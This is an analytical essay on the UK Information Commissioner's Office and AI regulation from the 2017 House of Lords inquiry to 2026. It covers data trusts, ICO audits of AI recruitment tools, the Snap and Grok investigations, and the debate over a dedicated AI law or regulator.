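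### Data trusts and the power to review deals

The Hall-Pesenti review had proposed data trusts to help organisations share data on agreed terms. Denham liked the idea, but told the committee that "the devil is in the detail" of how the trusts were governed, and that it would help if everyone used the same definitions.

The committee then added to the confusion by quoting the review as saying that a data trust would not be a legal entity or institution, but saying in the next paragraph that the review imagined organisations that individuals could join and help to govern. The second idea almost certainly came from other witnesses' written evidence, which the footnote cites. In its own recommendation, the committee complained that individuals would have no say under the current proposals.

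In paragraph 88 the committee proposed a much larger role for the ICO. It wanted the ICO to work with the CDEI on establishing data trusts, and to help public bodies estimate what their data was worth. It also recommended giving the ICO powers to review the terms of significant data supply agreements that public bodies were considering.

Hollick raised the idea of this power, which Denham had not asked for, when he asked whether she should judge if the public was getting enough in return for its data. She replied that the ICO considered the public interest when deciding whether a use of data was fair, but that his question was also a broader ethical one for the country. In the next session Hollick told the witnesses that they had "heard" the Commissioner would oversee the exploitation of public data. Javier Ruiz Diaz of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, doubted that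 the ICO could set financial terms and thought other instruments might be needed.

Early review would have dealt with Denham's complaint about the Royal Free, because the ICO would have seen the contract before the trust shared any records. Helping to price data is a different job, in which the ICO had no particular expertise, and a regulator that helped public bodies sell access to data might find it harder to object to a sale.

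In its June 2018 reply, BEIS agreed that public data could be valuable and said that knowing its value could help in negotiations. It was also exploring whether companies should have to be open about how they used public data as a condition of access. But its answer to paragraph 88 did not mention the ICO or the proposed power, and neither the 2018 nor the 2025 data protection Act gave the ICO that power. In July 2019 the health department published principles for NHS data deals, in which it told NHS bodies not to grant exclusive access. The principles addressed part of the same problem without involving the ICO in each contract.

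Data trusts never became the infrastructure that ministers had promised. The ODI ran three government-backed pilots in 2018 and 2019, on illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city data in Greenwich. It then defined a data trust as a legal structure for independent stewardship of data, although the review had said that a data trust would not be a legal entity. When peers followed up the inquiry in October 2020, the CDEI's chair, Roger Taylor, described data trusts as a privacy-enhancing technology and said the country was not doing "nearly enough" with such tools (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). Government plans have since moved towards central services, including a Health Data Research Service announced in April 2025 with up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust.

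### How the ICO audits AI now

The ICO's legal powers have grown since Denham gave evidence. Under the 1998 Act it could impose audits only on government departments and NHS bodies, and it needed the consent of any other organisation. The 2018 Act let it impose an audit on any organisation covered by data protection law. The 2025 Act provided for the ICO to require an organisation to commission and pay for an expert's report. This may help with the shortage of technical staff.

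The ICO also developed the audit methods it had said it lacked. In July 2020 it published guidance on AI and data protection as part of a framework for its auditors. Simon McDougall, then deputy commissioner, told the House of Lords that the guidance covered a system from the business case through coding and launch to measuring outcomes. He expected AI to turn out a little like cybersecurity, where most breaches come from basic errors rather than exotic attacks.

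The ICO has shown that it will look closely at a DPIA. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over its assessment of the risks posed by its chatbot My AI, particularly to children. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a final notice. By then the chatbot had been available to UK users for about a year.

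The ICO's largest published set of AI audits concerned recruitment. Between August 2023 and May 2024 it carried out voluntary audits of companies that developed or supplied AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. In November 2024 the ICO reported that it had made 296 recommendations and issued 42 advisory notes, and that the companies had accepted all the recommendations at least in part.

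Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred people's gender or ethnicity, sometimes just from their names. Companies did this partly to check for bias, but the results were not accurate enough for that. Some tools collected far more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely, building large databases of candidates without their knowledge. Several suppliers had also wrongly classed themselves as only processors of the data, which would have left the main legal duties with their customers.

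Many of these were the basic errors that McDougall had predicted, and following the seven steps of 2017 would have caught some of them. The companies went beyond the steps by trying to check for bias, but they did it badly. The audits were voluntary, so the results may make the industry look better than it is.

In its AI strategy of June 2025, the ICO turned its attention to the employers and recruitment platforms that use such tools, and it later found the gaps in human review that Reed Smith reported. In February 2026 it also opened formal investigations into X and the major AI developer xAI over the chatbot Grok's use of personal data, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people. One question was whether the companies had built suitable safeguards into Grok before releasing it.

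## Whether AI needed its own law or regulator

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened its investigations into Grok under general data protection law because the UK had no AI statute. It had recommended this arrangement in 2017. When the committee asked whether AI should be regulated, the ICO replied, "We do not think that AI should be regulated as a discrete topic." It wanted the government to look at the purpose and effects of using AI rather than at the technology.

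Insurance shows why it might make sense to regulate harmful practices rather than AI itself. An insurer can overcharge a group of customers using a neural network or a spreadsheet, and the customers lose the same amount either way. A rule against unfair pricing would cover both, while a rule about neural networks would not cover the spreadsheet and might apply to harmless software that sorts the insurer's post.

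The ICO accepted that AI could have irreversible consequences for people, and said organisations therefore needed clear compliance rules. It also had an interest in the outcome, since a separate AI regulator would probably have taken over some of its work.

### Who else opposed a general AI law

Michael Wooldridge, who headed Oxford's computer science department, made much the same argument in the committee's first session. According to the transcript, he said the UK's data protection law was robust and already dealt with many of the issues AI raised. He would look at particular areas, such as healthcare, but did not want a general AI law. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom agreed, but said little about legislation before turning to the longer-term aim that AI should benefit all of humanity.

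Neither of them stood to gain or lose powers, so their support counts for more than the ICO's own view. But Wooldridge added a qualification that the ICO did not make. He said the law was good "if we apply it", and that organisations were not applying it rigorously. Cloud storage users, for example, often could not find out which country their data was in.

Other witnesses had practical objections to an AI law. Chris Reed, a law professor, thought it impossible to write one regime for every kind of AI. Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at Surrey, warned that companies might stop calling their products AI to avoid the rules. The House of Lords Library (2023) told peers in a briefing that there was still no single agreed definition of AI.

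Privacy International and Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, pressed for stronger protection. Privacy International also wanted the Data Protection Bill to let groups like itself bring complaints without a victim's instruction. This would have helped people who did not know an organisation was misusing their data, but the government decided against it in 2021. Another campaign group, Big Brother Watch, asked for an independent body to supervise AI.

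The law firm Bristows argued that regulation can increase public trust in a risky technology, as it has in aviation. Denham had named trust as her most important concern, so this argument gave her a reason to support new rules. She could have replied that the GDPR was itself new regulation, but it covered only personal data.

### "At this stage"

In its 2018 report, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". It thought existing regulators were best placed to judge what their sectors needed, and asked the planned Government Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to look for gaps in the law.

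The committee agreed with the ICO, but its footnotes don't show that the ICO's evidence influenced it. It listed seven submissions for the view that existing law was sufficient, and the ICO's was not among them. For the arguments against a general law, it cited Reed, Fishenden and Wooldridge. It also complained that few of the witnesses who wanted regulation had said what the rules should contain.

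The ICO objected in principle to regulating by technology, whereas the committee thought it was too early for AI-specific regulation. The committee thought its proposed ethical code for AI might later become the basis for legislation.

Denham's influence is easier to trace on resources. The committee quoted her remark about changing a tyre on a moving car, then recommended asking the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, how to ensure that regulators, and the ICO in particular, had enough money. In its reply of June 2018, BEIS agreed that a blanket law would be inappropriate and accepted the argument for relying on existing regulators, but did not mention the National Audit Office. It cited £9 million for the CDEI and a £10 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which supported new approaches to emerging technology rather than the ordinary work of investigating complaints.

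### The limits the ICO conceded

The ICO said in its written evidence that "the law only takes us so far". It gave the example of empathic computing, in which software infers people's moods from the words they use online, how they type and which pictures they look at longest, then chooses content to match. The software processes personal data, so data protection law applies. The law requires the processing to be fair and the data to be relevant, but the ICO found these concepts very hard to apply to such a system. Typing speed may well be relevant to someone's mood, but that does not settle whether a company should use the person's mood to sell them things.

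The ICO also thought some uses of AI might always be unacceptable. It asked whether anyone should ever infer a person's guilt or innocence solely by automated means, citing a 2016 attempt by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang to distinguish convicted criminals from other people using photographs of their faces. It wondered where the legal and ethical limits should lie but did not suggest any.

The EU later set limits of this kind in its AI Act of 2024. The Act bans using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and bans using it to predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether someone will commit a crime. In the UK, the ICO warned in October 2022 that it had not yet seen any emotion-recognition technology that satisfied data protection law. A warning is less useful to employees than a ban, because an employer can still believe that its own system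 complies.

Data protection law was also limited in dealing with harm to society. The ICO wrote that the law deals well with the effects of data processing on the people the data is about, but that technology has broader effects. Political advertising soon provided an example. During her investigation into campaigns and platforms, Denham called in July 2018 for an "ethical pause" in the targeting of voters. In October she fined Facebook £500,000, the most the 1998 Act allowed. She could punish the misuse of personal data, but she would have had little power over the targeting's effect on an election if every campaign had obtained its data lawfully.

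### Data monopolies

Data protection law could not stop a merger made to gain data, as Denham had conceded, but it could restrict what the buyer did afterwards. Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, and in March 2018 WhatsApp promised the ICO not to share users' personal data with Facebook until it could do so in line with the GDPR. The promise protected users' privacy but gave Facebook's competitors none of the data they lacked.

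Wachter suggested to the committee that the GDPR's right to data portability might help, because people could move their data from a large company to a smaller one. But an AI start-up needs data on many people, and it would have to persuade each of them to move it.

The committee quoted Denham's remarks that monopolies were a vexing problem and that the public was increasingly concerned about them, but left out her point about mergers. Other witnesses were less worried. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said there were no data monopolies, because customers can give the same data to several companies. IBM thought competition authorities could deal with any abuses after they happened. The committee wanted earlier action and urged the government and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to "review proactively" how big technology companies used data. BEIS replied that the CMA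 had made digital markets a priority and was hiring data scientists, but did not promise the review.

Parliament gave the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) stronger powers in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The CMA can now set rules of conduct for companies with "strategic market status", and in October 2025 it gave this status to Google in search and to Apple and Google in mobile platforms. Denham was right that the competition authorities had a role, but they needed a new statute to perform it.

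### The ethics advisory body

The ICO wanted a data ethics advisory body to address the gaps. It would monitor the effects of technology on society, consult the public and look for problems that regulators had missed or had no power to address. It would also look for cases where society was losing the benefits of data because people misunderstood the law or no suitable law existed. It could then ask a regulator to clarify the rules, or recommend a change in the law. The ICO insisted that the body should complement existing regulators, not replace them.

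The Conservative manifesto of 2017 had already promised a data ethics commission. Wendy Hall, co-author of the Hall-Pesenti review, told the committee about this and about a similar recommendation from the Royal Society. The ICO said it was working with the government on the question. In October Denham spoke of "this new data ethics body that we are talking about" and suggested it could certify companies' internal ethics groups. The government announced the CDEI three weeks later. The ICO may well have influenced its design, but this would have been through private discussions, which could not appear in the committee's footnotes.

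In its passage on the CDEI, the committee shared the ICO's concern about overlap but did not cite the ICO, relying mainly on the minister, Matt Hancock. Hancock had compared the CDEI to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which is a regulator, and the government planned to give the CDEI a statutory basis. The committee warned against creating a regulator by accident, but added that the plans could serve as a blueprint for one if the country ever needed it.

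The committee also wanted the CDEI to draw up the ethical code, and suggested five principles as a starting point:

- AI should serve the common good and benefit humanity.
- It should be intelligible and fair.
- Nobody should use it to diminish the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities.
- All citizens have a right to education that lets them flourish alongside it.
- It should never have autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

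The third principle is the closest to the ICO's work, though it goes further than data protection law, which gives rights to individuals but not communities. The committee suggested the CDEI might oversee companies that signed up to the code and withdraw its seal of approval from those that broke it. This resembles Denham's idea of certifying ethics groups, but the committee did not cite her for it.

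The CDEI never received its statutory basis. In February 2021, more than three years after announcing the CDEI, ministers were still considering what its functions should be, according to the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The CDEI did publish useful work, including a review of bias in algorithms. In February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The ICO had wanted a body that could tell the government when the law was inadequate, which a team of civil servants inside the department responsible for AI policy is poorly placed to do in public.

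### A treaty on data

Baroness Bakewell asked Denham in October how national laws could cope with data that travels around the world. Denham thought standards were converging in much of the West, but did not think one region should keep judging whether another's laws were good enough to receive its data. She preferred an international treaty, which she said was "years away", and thought the UK was well placed to argue for it.

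The Council of Europe had a treaty on data protection, Convention 108, from 1981, and the UK signed an updated version in October 2018. Neither version has replaced the system Denham described. Since Brexit, the UK has itself depended on a European Commission decision that UK law is adequate, which the Commission renewed in December 2025. In September 2024 the UK also signed a Council of Europe convention on AI, human rights and democracy, but it does not settle the rules for sending data abroad.

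The committee did not take up Denham's treaty. It recommended a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree an ethical framework for AI. BEIS did not commit to one in its reply. The UK hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

### The follow-up of 2020

When peers followed up the inquiry in October 2020, Clement-Jones asked McDougall whether the ICO needed a broader remit that explicitly included AI. McDougall said such a remit would be hard to define. He said that most of the difficult cases the ICO saw involved personal data, and that the ICO did not feel there was "a really big gap".

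His answer counts against a cynical reading of the ICO's position in 2017, because an organisation intent on expanding would have accepted the offer. But the ICO mostly hears about the personal data cases it handles, so its workload would not reveal many of the gaps outside its remit.

The other two witnesses were less satisfied. Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, pointed out that the Court of Appeal had just found the legal framework for police facial recognition insufficient. She wanted some form of quality check before organisations used such technologies on the public. Roger Taylor of the CDEI agreed that social media needed new rules, but thought the more common problem was uncertainty about how to apply existing laws.

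Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and the Home Office began consulting on a legal framework for police facial recognition in December 2025. Both steps suggest that Kind judged the gaps more accurately than McDougall did.

The peers' follow-up report of December 2020, *No Room for Complacency*, still rejected cross-cutting regulation. It called for the ICO to prepare a training course on AI and data ethics for other regulators by July 2021. The UK Government replied that a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations would form a sub-group, chaired by the ICO, to consider what training they needed. The government said this might lead to a course, but did not accept the deadline. The House of Lords (2022) did not debate the follow-up report until May 2022.

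### From the white paper to 2026

The government's AI white paper of March 2023 was close to what the ICO had recommended in 2017. It proposed that existing regulators, rather than a new one, apply five principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions. The principles had no statutory force, so a regulator could act on them only where its existing powers allowed.

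ChatGPT had appeared four months before the white paper. By July, one speaker in the House of Lords (2023) thought that the white paper had in some respects been "overtaken by events". In August the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report that set out twelve challenges, including bias, access to data, legal liability and threats to human existence. It called for a tightly focused AI bill in the next session of Parliament.

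The government did not introduce a separate law or regulator for AI. In February 2024 it gave regulators £10 million to build their expertise and asked them to explain how they would approach AI. In the strategy it published that April, the ICO wrote that the white paper's principles largely matched those it already enforced, and that many of the risks called for properly resourced regulators rather than sweeping new legislation. John Edwards, who succeeded Denham as commissioner after she left in 2021, was making the same argument she had made.

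The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised legislation for the companies developing the most powerful AI models, but had not introduced it by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes, who sat on the 2017 committee, had put forward his own bill to create an AI authority before the election. It fell when Parliament dissolved, and he reintroduced it in March 2025. The House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a June 2026 debate, opened by the Archbishop of Canterbury, on AI's impact on relationships and society. The motion was to "take note", which changes no law. As of December 2026, the UK still appears to have neither a general AI Act nor a dedicated AI regulator.

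The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides for an Information Commission, run by a board, to replace the ICO's single Commissioner. The Act also requires the regulator to consider the desirability of promoting innovation and competition. Denham told the committee in 2017 that the choice was "innovation and privacy, not innovation or privacy", and the new duties will test whether a regulator can always promote innovation while protecting privacy.

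### Has the approach lasted?

The arrival of ChatGPT is good evidence for the ICO's approach. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked the service under the GDPR, which the EU had passed six years before the product existed. The EU's AI Act, which was written specifically for AI, needed revision before it had fully taken effect. The European Commission's first draft, published in 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

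The ICO has also applied its old principles to new systems. In a January 2026 report on AI agents, it said that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they develop or use handle personal data. This follows from Denham's 2017 position that people and organisations are responsible for what their software does.

But applying general law can be slow. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI £7.5 million for collecting images of faces from the internet to build a facial recognition database. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that the ICO lacked jurisdiction over the American company. In October 2025, more than three years after the fine, a higher tribunal largely sided with the ICO and sent the case back.

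Some fields also lack a strong regulator to apply the white paper's principles. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute identified recruitment and employment among them. The ICO has audited how recruitment tools use personal data, but it is not responsible for employment law as a whole.

Data protection law was never meant to cover some risks from the most powerful models. A model that can help someone design a weapon or break into a computer network is dangerous whether or not it processes personal data. The government's AI Security Institute tests models for such abilities, but it relies on developers' cooperation and cannot stop a release. The ICO's advice to look at purpose and effects is also harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer releases it before anyone knows all the ways people will use it. A narrow law on the testing and release of these models would go against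 the ICO's advice not to regulate the technology itself, but it would address those risks.
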